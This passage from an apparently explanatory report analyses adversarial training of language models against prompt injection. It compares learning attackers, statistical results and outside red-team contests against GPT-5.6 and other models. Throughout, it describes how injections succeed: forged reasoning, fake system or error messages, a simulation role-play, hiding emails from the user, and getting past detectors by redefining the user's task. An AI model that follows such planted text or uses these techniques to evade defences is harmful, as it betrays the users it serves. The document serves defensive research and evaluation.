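For small models, training against a learning attacker probably makes the model moderately harder to attack than training against a fixed one does. Whether the same holds for a flagship depends partly on how quickly the fixed attacker stops succeeding. A prompted attacker that regularly breaks a small model may almost never break a flagship, which would then learn little from its attacks. That is a good reason to expect a trained attacker to matter more for a strong target, but nobody has published an experiment that tests this.

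Liu and colleagues provide some evidence on the effect of model size. The average improvement from self-play on recorded attacks grew from 33.4 percent for the 3-billion-weight Qwen model to 39.5 percent at 7 billion and 44.7 percent at 14 billion. But these figures compare self-play with the original models, and the trend didn't hold for live attacks. The success rate of X-Teaming, a live attack, fell by 29.5 percent for the smallest model and by only 13.2 percent for the largest. All three models are also much smaller than a flagship model.

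Prompted attackers also improve with size, which could narrow their gap with trained attackers. The fixed attacker in the study by Paulus and colleagues was a 7-billion-parameter model that couldn't test its drafts. OpenAI's realistic alternative to GPT-Red was a much stronger attacker, GPT-5.5 with the same query tool. GPT-Red would justify its cost as a source of training data only if the target learned something from its extra successes that it couldn't learn from GPT-5.5's attacks.

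Gains on a weak target can also disappear on a stronger one. Guo and colleagues found this when they tested safeguards around the model, such as repeating the developer's rule after the untrusted message or having a second model rewrite the answer. Several of these made the original GPT-5 Mini more robust with little loss of ability. After training had made the model more robust, the same safeguards helped little, reduced its ability more, and in some cases made it less robust.

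Small experiments can also draw on stronger models, which a flagship's developer doesn't have. Zhang and colleagues first trained their 9-billion-weight attacker on 3,995 successful attack conversations that two more powerful models had written. OpenAI had no stronger model to learn from when it built GPT-Red.

The experiments also differ from GPT-5.6's training because GPT-Red had finished learning before it wrote attacks for GPT-5.6, and none of these studies tested a skilled attacker that had stopped learning. If self-play helps mainly because the attacker adapts to the target's changing weaknesses, GPT-5.6 missed much of the benefit, but it got most of the benefit if self-play helps because the attacker builds up a large stock of tricks.

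The studies also leave out the kind of attack in the furniture shop example. OpenAI compared its three attackers on direct injections, and the academic teams compared theirs on jailbreaks. Guo and colleagues found gains on agent tests, which suggests that training on one kind of conflict can help with another, but they used a prompted attacker. OpenAI could run the missing comparison without retraining Sol by hardening copies of the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, on email and browsing tasks. It would train one copy of each model on GPT-Red's attacks and another on attacks from a prompted GPT-5.5, then train a fresh attacker against each copy. If the advantage from using GPT-Red were larger on Terra than on Luna, that would be a reason to expect an advantage on Sol as well.

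## What happens when a target learns one attacker's style

Thousands of attacks from a trained attacker can teach the target very little if most of them are the same attack in different words. The target then does well against that attacker but badly against others. This happens only when the attacker keeps repeating itself and the target learns what the repeated attacks have in common instead of a rule that would cover attacks in general.

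### Why attackers repeat themselves

An attacker trained only on success gets no extra reward for using a second trick once the first one works. Suppose an attacker starts by using two tricks equally often against Maria's assistant, one that succeeds in 50 percent of attempts and one that succeeds in 40 percent. If each round of training multiplies each trick's share of the attempts by its success rate, then rescales the shares to total 100 percent, the better trick makes up 90 percent of attempts after ten rounds and 99 percent after twenty. The other trick still works 40 percent of the time, but almost none of the attacks that the target trains on will use it.

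Real training is less tidy than this, but it has the same tendency, especially when the target is frozen and so never learns to resist the trick the attacker uses most.

Programs that search without learning can also get stuck near their starting point. Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI in two ways against an open model, Qwen3.6-35B, with 529 attempts per scenario each time. When AutoPI kept reworking one strong starting attack, it broke 67.0 percent of scenarios. Those successes used 20 of the 34 techniques in the researchers' taxonomy, and 99 percent of them kept a technique from the starting attack. When AutoPI tried every technique in turn, it broke 42.9 percent of scenarios but succeeded with 31 techniques.

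Some attackers are rewarded for variety. RL-Hammer, an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, has optional bonuses that compare its attacks by counting shared sequences of words or measuring the distance between numerical representations of the texts. According to He and colleagues, RL-Hammer's developers reported that it earned these bonuses by changing capital letters, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start, without changing the underlying trick.

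*PISmith* (2026) presents a newer attacker with a different bonus, which rewards unpredictable word choice. The bonus is mainly meant to help the attacker find its first successes against strong defences. It shrinks once the average success rate passes a threshold, so the attacker has less incentive to explore once it has found attacks worth repeating.

Similar wording doesn't reliably show that two attacks use the same technique. Two emails can use the same trick, such as claiming that the assistant has finished Maria's task and should start on the next one, with hardly any words in common. Emails that use different tricks can also share nearly all their words, including the same address and account number. RL-Hammer and PISmith were built to test defences, where one reliable trick is enough to prove a weakness. Repeating that trick becomes a problem when a developer trains a model on their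 output.

### How the target picks up the style

Suppose 950 of the 1,000 attacks in a training set claim that Maria's task is finished. An assistant that learned to disregard such claims would resist 95 percent of the set, leaving only 50 attacks from which it could learn anything else. An assistant that learned never to take orders from a stranger's email would resist all 1,000. Because the two rules earn nearly the same reward, training favours the general one only slightly. In the terms used by Ye and colleagues, the first assistant has memorised attacks and the second perceives roles.

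*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks that exploit this kind of learning. Models trained on older sets of injections had mostly seen direct commands. A search program got past them with text that described the harmful action in the first person, as part of work already under way, and contained no command. This kept the attacker's goal but removed the cues the models had learned to reject.

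The same team then tested whether training on attacks from a learning attacker would fix the problem. They took a training set of fixed attacks, added attacks that RL-Hammer had found against the small open model Qwen3-4B, and trained the model to imitate safe responses. RL-Hammer's attacks clustered on two templates from the AgentDojo benchmark. One presents the attacker's order as an important message to deal with first, and the other imitates the technical description of a tool. The last column of the table shows the results when the researchers also taught the model to check before each action whether it served the user's task.

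| Measure | Original model | Trained on the clustered attacks | Same, with the task check |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unseen family of attacks, success rate | 25.7% | 30.7% | not given |
| All unseen recorded attacks, average success rate | 33.3% | 19.6% | 4.2% |
| Adaptive search on 40 hard tasks, success rate | 57.5% | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 61.9% | 49.5% | 54.6% |

Damianakis and Psounis cite the first row as evidence that narrow training can make a model easier to attack. Successful attacks rose from 108 to 129 in 420 cases. Treating the two samples as independent gives a 95 percent interval of about −1 to +11 percentage points for the change. The training appears not to have helped against that family, but it may have had no effect rather than made the model easier to attack.

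The average in the second row probably includes the two familiar templates, so its drop may not mean that the training helped in general. The original model's 33.3 percent matches its average over five attacks that the PIPETTE paper lists, and both templates are among the five. They succeeded 27.4 and 41.9 percent of the time against the original model. If the training had stopped both templates from ever succeeding and left the other three attacks unchanged, the average would have fallen by 13.9 points, and it actually fell by 13.7. Nearly all the improvement could therefore have come from the two templates that the training attacks resembled.

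The last column is more encouraging, because the task check cut the average success rate from 19.6 to 4.2 percent with the same narrow set of attacks. The check refers to what Maria asked for, which the furniture shop can't rewrite, so it doesn't depend on how the attack is worded. Narrow training data seems to do less damage when the target also learns a reason for its decision. But the adaptive search succeeded on 11 of the 40 hard tasks.

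### Variety at a fixed number of attacks

Adding attacks to a training set changes both its size and its variety, so a cleaner experiment holds the size constant, as *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) did for jailbreaks. As Damianakis and Psounis summarise it, robustness to unseen attacks improved as the training set covered more attack skills. The study also found, according to He and colleagues, that later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine skills from earlier ones. If that holds for prompt injection, a developer could prepare for future attacks by covering most of the skills they will combine, without having to foresee every attack.

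According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, the 2024 HarmBench paper found that adversarial training protected a model least against attacks unlike the one it had trained on. Both this finding and the earlier one on variety concern jailbreaks, so the size of these effects may not carry over to injections.

He et al. tried something similar for injections. They divided RL-Hammer's training into phases of 50 steps, trained a new copy of the target on each phase's attacks, and tested every copy on ChatInject, an attack that imitates the markers between turns of a conversation. When RL-Hammer wasn't rewarded for new techniques, ChatInject's success rate rose from 20 percent against the first phase's copy to 25 percent against the fifth's. With the reward, it fell from 50 to 20 percent.

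The trends fit the theory, but the end points give it little support. After the fifth phase, the two versions differed by only 5 percentage points, and the best result with the reward equalled the first result without it. The large improvement in the run with the reward was partly due to its poor start.

### A larger set of attacks and no better target

The PIPETTE paper, by He and colleagues, tests the question more directly. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. RL-Hammer and PISmith each attacked a frozen copy of Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith broke 68.75 percent of the tasks at least once, with 7,132 successful attacks in about 16,000 attempts. RL-Hammer broke 33.39 percent, with 4,282 successful attacks in about 32,000 attempts.

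The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection by reinforcement learning. They then tested both copies on 40 AgentDojo tasks, chosen because simple recorded attacks had already succeeded on them against the original model. Neither copy had trained on these tasks or on the three test attacks, which were ChatInject, tree of attacks with pruning, and a genetic search that keeps a population of attacks and mutates the promising ones. The last two, both search programs, had about 250 attempts at each task.

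The strongest attack hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of the 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11. The difference is 20 percentage points. If the two sets of results are treated as independent samples, its uncertainty is:

- standard error = √(0.475 × 0.525 ÷ 40 + 0.275 × 0.725 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.106
- 95 percent interval = 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.106, or about −0.8 to +40.8 percentage points

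The interval just includes zero, so the difference could be due to chance. However, the samples weren't independent, because both copies faced the same 40 tasks. A paired test would use this by looking only at the tasks on which one copy was hijacked and the other wasn't. The totals of 19 and 11 fix the difference between those two groups at eight tasks but leave their sizes open:

| Only the PISmith copy hijacked | Only the RL-Hammer copy hijacked | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
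|---|---|---|
| 8 tasks | 0 tasks | 0.8% |
| 10 tasks | 2 tasks | 3.9% |
| 11 tasks | 3 tasks | 5.7% |
| 19 tasks | 11 tasks | 20% |

The result would be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the RL-Hammer copy did worse on no more than two tasks. Readers can't check this because the paper gives only totals, not the outcome for each task. The test would also have to use the same attack on both copies, but the published figure for each copy is the highest of three success rates, which may come from a different attack for each copy.

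He and colleagues repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning and with a Llama model that has 8 billion weights. The next table shows how many of the 40 tasks the strongest attack broke. The last column covers attacks collected by PIPETTE, the team's own system.

| Target and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
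| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

Training on PISmith's attacks produced the weaker target in three of the four set-ups, but in two of them the gap was only one or two tasks. If the two collections were equally good, RL-Hammer would still come out ahead in at least three of four set-ups about 31 percent of the time. The Llama rows are also weak evidence about the effect of collection size, because the two collections for that model were almost equal, at 1,783 and 1,671 attacks.

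Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that the tool with more working attacks "produced the weaker defense", though it also warns that the test was small and confined to known weak spots. The evidence better supports the more modest conclusion that PISmith did not produce the clearly stronger target a developer would expect from a tool that broke twice as many of Qwen3-4B's practice tasks and supplied two thirds more attacks.

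### PIPETTE's reward for new techniques

To test whether repetition was the cause, He and colleagues counted techniques instead of texts. A language model reads each successful attack and describes how it redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. A method called dictionary learning then condenses thousands of these descriptions into 32 basic techniques, several of which can be combined in one attack. Another language model grades how fully the known techniques explain each new attack, and the researchers convert that grade to a score from 0 to 1.

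They first used the score to measure how well each attacker's growing collection explained the unseen ChatInject attacks. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20. PISmith's stopped improving after the first two intervals and sometimes drifted down. Thousands of later attacks added almost nothing to the score.

The downward drift points to a flaw in the measure, because a collection that only grows can't lose a technique. According to He and colleagues, repeated attacks may crowd out rarer ones when the method chooses its 32 basic techniques. The team also hasn't checked the grading model against human judgment.

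PIPETTE turns the same score into a reward:

bonus for a new technique = A × (1 − E)

Here A is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E is the score for how well known techniques explain it. Suppose PIPETTE has already listed fake error messages as a technique that works on Maria's assistant. Another fake error message that succeeds with a score of 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.1, however original its wording. A successful attack with forged reasoning might score 0.2 and earn 0.8. Failed attacks earn no bonus, even if their text is strange. PIPETTE rebuilds its list of techniques every 25 training steps and keeps the old entries, so the attacker can't earn the bonus again by going back to an earlier trick.

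PIPETTE's collection explained the unseen attacks much better by the team's measure, scoring about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B. Training on it also produced the best target in all four set-ups. After reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, the strongest attack broke 8 tasks when the target had trained on PIPETTE's collection and 19 when it had trained on PISmith's. The interval for that difference excludes zero.

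Factors other than variety could also explain the result. PIPETTE collected the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B. It also practiced each task about three times as often as the other two attackers, because it worked on twelve tasks in each training step while they worked on four. He and colleagues acknowledge that the collections differ in size and sampling. The comparison lacks a run of PIPETTE with everything the same except the bonus.

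### Training the target to keep working

The second half of PIPETTE trains the target to check, before it acts, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's task. A language model reviews the target's notes and rewards it for making both checks.

The target also gets credit or blame for individual words, to discourage it from abandoning tasks. The training software knows exactly where the attack is, so it can calculate how likely each word would be if someone had told the target to ignore the attack, and how likely if someone had told it to obey:

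credit for a word = log(probability if told to ignore ÷ probability if told to obey)

Suppose Maria's assistant starts writing a command to send off her tax return. If the next word has a probability of 1 percent under the first instruction and 60 percent under the second, its credit is log(1/60), or about −4.1. A word in her list of meetings might have probabilities of 50 and 10 percent, so its credit is about +1.6. The software subtracts the average credit, limits the result to between −2 and 2, and adds a tenth of it to the score for the whole attempt. This way, the assistant can get some credit for starting the list even if it doesn't finish.

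Recorded attacks almost never worked on the resulting models. Across five unseen attacks on AgentDojo, the average success rate fell from 33.3 to 0.5 percent for Qwen3-4B and from 13.5 to 0.4 percent for Llama-8B. The harder test was the genetic search, with up to 248 attempts at each of the 40 tasks:

| Target | Attack success before | Attack success after PIPETTE | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
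|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model, to follow the instruction hierarchy, so its 92.5 percent shows that this training alone gave it little protection on these tasks. Other hardened models also did worse than PIPETTE's model. The search broke 12.5 percent of tasks on a Llama-8B trained with Meta-SecAlign and 30.0 percent on a Qwen3.6-27B trained with SecOPD.

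The models remained about as useful on ordinary tasks, with Qwen3-4B rising from 61.9 to 64.9 percent. Results under attack were more mixed. Against the genetic search, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task in 97.5 percent of cases before the training and 90.0 percent after it.

In an ablation on Qwen3-4B, training on PIPETTE's attacks with a simple reward for finishing the task safely cut ChatInject's success rate from 46.2 to 3.6 percent. The two questions lowered it to 2.4 percent, and the credit for individual words to 1.4 percent. Those two additions mainly made the model more useful. With both, it completed 58.1 percent of users' tasks under attack, compared with 45.5 percent with the simple reward. A similar check improved robustness much more in the earlier paper, where the training attacks were narrow. The two experiments used different training methods and tests, but together they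 suggest that a varied set of attacks and an explicit check can partly substitute for each other.

PIPETTE's results have clear limits. The adaptive attackers ran on a model with only 4 billion weights. The practice tasks come from an extension of AgentDojo, so training and testing shared some tools and similar attack goals, but no individual tasks. Most important, the team made a single pass and never trained a new attacker against the finished target. They write that a single pass can't reveal weaknesses that arise only in the hardened model. They also suspect that a new attacker would succeed too rarely to learn, a problem *Climbing the Hill* solved by starting on easier targets.

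### Whether many targets protected GPT-5.6

OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets because attackers trained against a single target often settled on a few tricks. In the experiment on nine frozen targets, many attacks that worked on one target failed on others, and Wallace and colleagues conclude that the attacker had found different strategies for different models.

The result doesn't establish that conclusion. An attack can fail on a second model because of its wording, even if the underlying trick would work there. In the car-brand example, one wording of GPT-Red's trick mostly failed on a target where the others worked. Nine wordings of one trick, each fitted to one model, could produce the same pattern of failures as nine separate techniques. To distinguish these cases, OpenAI would have to sort the attacks by technique, as PIPETTE does, or rewrite each one for the other targets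 before replaying it.

Using many targets also discourages an attacker from repeating a trick only if some of the targets resist it. If they all share a weakness, the attacker gains as much by repeating itself as it would against a single target. GPT-Red's targets were all OpenAI models, which probably share weaknesses because they share much of their training. Forged reasoning, for example, works on many models, and Wallace and colleagues saw many variations built on it.

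OpenAI judges GPT-Red's variety by reading its attacks. Wallace and colleagues report strong diversity, even between attempts at the same scenario, but they give no count of techniques. The eight random examples they print suggest a narrower range. At least six rely on text that imitates a trusted source, such as the system, the target's own reasoning, a testing program or an error report. These would all fall mainly into the same one of the six classes in Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy. Eight examples are too few to describe a whole training set, and they differ in other ways, but they contain little social pressure or role-play.

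GPT-5.6 is probably less exposed than the small models in these studies. The attacks it trained against came from a far wider range of tasks, and it trained on many other things at the same time. GPT-Red responds well to guidance about which strategy to use, so OpenAI can direct it to techniques it neglects. GPT-5.6 often dismisses an injection in its notes because of where the injection came from, which resembles the check that helped so much in the two-template experiment.

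These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. GPT-5.6 did well on the tasks and strong attacks that OpenAI held out from training, but GPT-Red wrote those attacks too. On attacks from an outside source, Gray Swan, it barely improved on GPT-5.5, and it often followed planted messages on a simulated message board. Either overfitting to GPT-Red's style or a general weakness that the training didn't address would produce these results, and OpenAI hasn't published the tests that would distinguish between them.

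### How to detect overfitting

Before training the target, a developer can check whether the number of successful attacks keeps rising while the number of distinct techniques stays flat. If so, further attacks will probably teach the target little. Help Net Security advises buyers to ask vendors how many techniques their testing covered, since the number of successful attacks mostly reflects how much testing they did.

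During training, the developer should track familiar and unfamiliar attacks separately. A target that is learning a general rule gets better at resisting both. If success rates keep falling for familiar attacks but level off or rise for unfamiliar ones, the target is learning the attacker's style, and the developer can go back to an earlier version, as image researchers did. The developer should also measure the success rate for each family of attacks, because the average can fall by 14 points while the rate for one family rises.

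A tester can check whether a finished target reacts to the style of attacks by rewording them, as Ye and colleagues did, or by keeping the style and removing the attack. For example, the furniture shop might send Maria a genuine delivery notice that says an order is complete and lists the next steps. An assistant that ignores the notice, or stops work when it sees it, has learned to avoid a kind of phrasing. The tester should also try attacks in new places, since Anthropic found that training on tool results left a gap in protection against attacks in text that users paste in.

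A stronger test is to leave out a whole technique, which requires a second training run. A developer could remove every attack that uses forged reasoning from the training set, train a copy of the target on the rest, and then attack the copy with forged reasoning. If the copy resists almost as well as the original, the training generalizes beyond its examples. If the copy fails, the original's success against forged reasoning is little evidence that it will resist a technique nobody has thought of yet.

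A developer can get the same information from a fresh attacker by recording how it wins as well as how often. If its successes are spread across techniques in roughly the same proportions as in the training set, the target is weak in general and needs more or better training. If they come mostly from techniques that were rare in the training set, the target has overfitted, and more attacks from the old attacker won't help.

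## Attacks by outsiders and experience with live products

A developer that tests its own model also chooses the attacker. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations showed how much that choice can matter. They attacked twelve published defences, most with reported attack success rates near zero, using the method that looked most likely to beat each one.

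### Twelve defences under stronger attack

Their methods included an attacker model trained with reinforcement learning, a search program that repeatedly rewrote its attacks, and a contest for human attackers. They set no tight limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a determined attacker could break a defence, not how much computing power it would take.

| How the defence works | Defence | Result of the adaptive attack |
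|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% success |
| Changes to the prompt | RPO | 98% |
| Training the model | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training the model | StruQ | Success in every case tested |
| Training the model | Meta-SecAlign | 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
| A separate filter | PIGuard | 71% |
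| A hidden check | MELON | 76%, or 95% with a description of the defence |
| A hidden check | Data Sentinel | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |

The three trained models are the closest to GPT-5.6. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks, and StruQ and Meta-SecAlign are meant to stop prompt injections. Their developers trained them on attacks generated by simple rules and optimisation programs. Most of the learning attacker's attempts against these defences imitated system messages.

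A good early result can mislead. SecAlign was trained on two simple kinds of attack, and according to Damianakis and Psounis, its developers reported that it also resisted stronger attacks that were not in its training. But its successor, Meta-SecAlign, failed almost completely against a search that adapted to it. The strength of the search matters, though. A search by He and colleagues broke only 12.5 percent of tasks on a small model with Meta-SecAlign training.

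Nasr and colleagues blame the failures on training against fixed or weak attacks. They argue that in image research, adversarial training produced real robustness only when it searched for new attacks throughout training, and then only against the types of attack included in the search. GPT-5.6's training falls between these two approaches, because a learning attacker wrote the attacks but apparently did so in advance.

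Data Sentinel suggests that training against an optimised attacker may not be enough either. Its developers fine-tuned a language model to detect attacks, using the same kind of min-max objective that Mądry and colleagues used for image classifiers. The developers reported that the detector missed almost no attacks, but Nasr and colleagues' attacker got past it every time by redefining the user's task instead of openly replacing it.

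These results show that a defence can fail, but not how much harder it made the attacker's job. A defence that raises the number of attempts an attack needs from one to 10,000 would still count as broken. OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 is harder to attack than earlier models, so testing that claim requires counting attempts.

### A public contest against thirteen models

Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report such counts from a contest for human attackers. Gray Swan ran the contest in late 2025 with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and the UK AI Security Institute. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

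The contest had 41 scenarios: 18 in which an agent used ordinary tools, 15 in coding and 8 in which it operated a computer through its screen. In one, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker, who controls part of a marketing email, tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

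Participants could see the conversation up to that point and the exact action they had to trigger, which a real attacker usually couldn't. They didn't know which model they were attacking, because the website hid the names.

The contestants succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even so, they made about 12,000 attempts against Opus 4.5 and broke 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results. They broke all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For all the models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was little sign that the contestants were running out of weaknesses to find.

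Opus 4.5 had the lowest share of broken scenarios, at 35 percent. OpenAI's figure of 13 percent for humans against GPT-5.1, in its copy of this contest, is therefore probably not the share the whole crowd broke. GPT-Red's 84 percent may still beat the crowd, but by a smaller margin than in the published comparison.

Attacks succeeded notably more often against Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was specially trained to resist injections, than against the general-purpose Claude and GPT models. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak link between a model's robustness and its score on hard science questions, and suggest that each developer's training methods matter more than general ability.

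### Which attacks carry over between models

After the contest, the researchers selected 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them against every model. The 44 of these that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest targets, never worked on Opus 4.5. Attacks that get past a well-defended model seem to exploit weaknesses that many models share, while attacks on weak models often rely on tricks that no longer work on better-trained models.

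Most of the attacks in the replayed set had originally succeeded against less robust models, and Opus 4.5 already resisted 97.5 percent of them. If OpenAI used a similar selection when it tested GPT-5.6 on recorded attacks from the same contest, the model's perfect score in July 2026 was only a small advance on the best model of 2025. Replaying also weakens attacks, because many didn't work a second time even on the model they had originally beaten.

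### What people add to an automated search

In the most widely successful attack in the contest, one participant told the agent that it was inside a simulation, with a control panel that the attacker's text could operate. That participant wrote all 63 successful versions, which differed only slightly and worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

Automated attackers seem to find this kind of idea less often. Damianakis and Psounis labelled the successful attacks on Qwen3.6-35B by AutoPI and three rival programs. Two of the rivals had one success each that used role-play or an invented situation, and the third had none. AutoPI had 16, because its instructions made it try every technique on a list. The printed examples of GPT-Red's attacks also contain little role-play.

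Human attackers also use techniques that automated attackers find. Forged reasoning, which OpenAI credits GPT-Red with discovering, had the highest success rate of the 27 strategies that Dziemian and colleagues identified, at 4.3 percent compared with about 3.2 percent for all attempts. Most of the models ran with reasoning switched off, so the contest doesn't show how well the technique works on a model with reasoning switched on.

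Human attackers can also spread an attack over several turns of conversation, and OpenAI acknowledges that such attacks are one of the gaps in GPT-Red's training. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes Gray Swan's previous contest, which allowed multi-turn attacks. In one, a user talked a medical assistant into disclosing another patient's records. According to Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, the contest produced 60,000 violations of the agents' rules, about one in every 25 conversations.

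Contests also miss some weaknesses. The organisers chose the scenarios and the harmful goals, the attacker had a single turn in the 2025 injection contest, and a few skilled people produced a large share of the successes. Many of the other participants may have copied attacks that already worked, as an attacker model does when it is rewarded only for success.

### AutoPI against two current models

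AutoPI was not used to train any of its targets. It is cheap to run and needs no training, so it resembles what a moderately skilled outsider might use. Damianakis and Psounis compared it with other attack programs on AgentDojo. The programs had roughly equal amounts of computing against Qwen3.6-35B, but different numbers of attempts against Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller commercial model from Anthropic.

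| Attacker | Scenarios broken, Qwen3.6-35B | Scenarios broken, Haiku 5.5 | Attempts per scenario on Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's fixed attack | 10.4% | 4 of 97 | 1 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 5 of 97 | 50 to 200 |
| *Climbing the Hill* | 84.1% | 5 of 97 | 100 |
| AutoPI, trying every technique | 42.9% | 6 of 97 | Up to 529 |
| AutoPI, reworking the fixed attack | 68.2% | 6 of 97 | Up to 601 |

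Adapting the attack made it far more effective against Qwen, but against Haiku, hundreds of further attempts broke only two more scenarios than the fixed attack had broken on its first try. The adaptive attack succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 2 to 13 percent for the success rate on such scenarios. This is good evidence that a model can resist adaptive attackers from outside its training, and it makes the sweeping failures of 2025 seem less inevitable.

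These tests didn't use the strongest possible attackers. AutoPI used Qwen3.6-35B to write its attacks, and each attack was one short line using a single technique. AgentDojo has been public since 2024, so developers have had time to learn its tasks. The results for Haiku and other Claude models can't be attributed to training with a learned attacker.

### Independent tests of GPT-5.6

The most thorough outside test of GPT-5.6 is *Climbing the Hill*, by researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Purdue University. They used AgentDyn, a benchmark with 560 injection cases in shopping, software projects and daily life. Their attacker was a small open model with 4 billion weights and no access to the target's weights or output probabilities.

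Attackers trained directly against Luna or Terra, the two smaller GPT-5.6 models, failed all ten attempts at each of the 560 cases. They never succeeded during training, so they had nothing to learn from. The team then trained an attacker on the older GPT-5-nano, moved it to Luna once it could sometimes succeed there, and finally moved it to Terra. This attacker succeeded within ten attempts in 93.8 percent of cases against Luna and 45.0 percent against Terra.

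The attacker's success depended strongly on the order of targets. When the team started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, the attacker broke only 1.4 percent of cases against Luna. When they skipped Luna, it broke 1.6 percent against Terra. A developer that sells a range of models may be giving attackers the intermediate steps they need to break the stronger ones.

When every attack in a test fails, the usual upper bound on the success rate applies only to the attacker that was tested. A tester who stopped after the first attempt at training would have reported 5,600 attacks on Luna with no successes, which would have looked like very strong statistical evidence of security, yet another attacker of the same size broke nearly every case.

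An attacker far narrower than GPT-Red was enough to break Terra in some cases, although OpenAI's researchers had expected outsiders to struggle to match GPT-Red. The attacker was trained only on software projects, yet it broke 45.0 percent of the daily-life cases and 31.7 percent of the shopping cases against Terra. Damianakis and Psounis estimate that this kind of three-stage training would take at least 78 hours of GPU time on their own hardware, though the original training also used paid queries to OpenAI's models.

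Sol, the flagship, did much better. The attacker that had finished training on Terra succeeded against Sol in 7.3 percent of cases, but it hadn't trained against Sol. Terra had looked similarly strong before the attacker trained on it, when the attacker trained on Luna succeeded in only 6.1 percent of cases. The published results don't show whether training against Sol would raise the success rate in the same way or whether Sol would be harder to learn from.

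Outside tests also reverse OpenAI's ranking of the three models. The next table combines OpenAI's rates (as reported by TechRepublic), Anthropic's results on Gray Swan's benchmark (as reproduced by Schneier), and the results from *Climbing the Hill*.

| Attacks | What the figure counts | Luna | Terra | Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect | Attempts that succeed | 2.94% | 3.32% | 3.77% |
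| Gray Swan's contests | Success within 15 attempts | 43.9% | 30.4% | 20.0% |
| *Climbing the Hill* | Success within 10 attempts | 93.8% | 45.0% | 7.3%, with no training on Sol |

The rows use different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The three models are almost equally robust against GPT-Red, with the smallest slightly ahead, but the smallest is by far the easiest for outsiders to attack. Probably all three learned to resist GPT-Red's attacks about equally well, while resistance to unfamiliar attacks depended more on the larger models' ability to reason about what they were reading. If so, GPT-Red's tests miss much of the difference between robust and vulnerable models, and the near-equal rates don't rule out general ability as a cause of Sol's robustness, though they seemed to.

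Another academic test gives OpenAI's training more support. *Divide and Inject* (2026) examines whether agents will piece together an injection that reaches them in fragments, a kind of attack that GPT-Red's limits on editing put largely outside its practice. These are the paper's average success rates for two OpenAI models:

| Where the agent worked | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| Email | 66.7% | 37.0% |
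| GitHub | 44.4% | 7.4% |
| Slack | 37.0% | 0.0% |

The percentages are consistent with 27 cases in each setting. If so, attacks succeeded in 40 of 81 cases against GPT-5.1 and 12 of 81 against Luna. More than a third of the email attacks still worked against Luna. GPT-5.1 is a useful baseline because OpenAI began using GPT-Red's predecessors only after that model. Luna did better even though it is the smallest GPT-5.6 model, but several releases separate the two, so the cause of the gain is uncertain.

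*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, shows the same trend up to GPT-5.4 in its main comparison of OpenAI's models, which gives no figure for GPT-5.6. A language-model judge counted 26.3 percent of attacks against GPT-5 as successful, and 12.6 percent of those against GPT-5.4. GPT-5-Nano, an older and weaker model, had the lowest rate, at 8.4 percent. It completed only 21.2 percent of ordinary tasks by the benchmark's automatic checks, so it may often have been unable to do what the attacker wanted. GPT-5-Nano was also the easy first target in *Climbing the Hill*.

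Government institutes have helped to organise the contests, and NIST, the US standards agency, recommends them for testing AI systems under pressure. Its AI centre, CAISI, and the UK AI Security Institute received the full data from the 2025 injection contest. Neither appears to have published its own injection test of GPT-5.6. The contest results that OpenAI and Anthropic have published for GPT-5.6 come from replaying recorded attacks, which can't adapt to the model.

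### The retraining loop for ChatGPT Atlas

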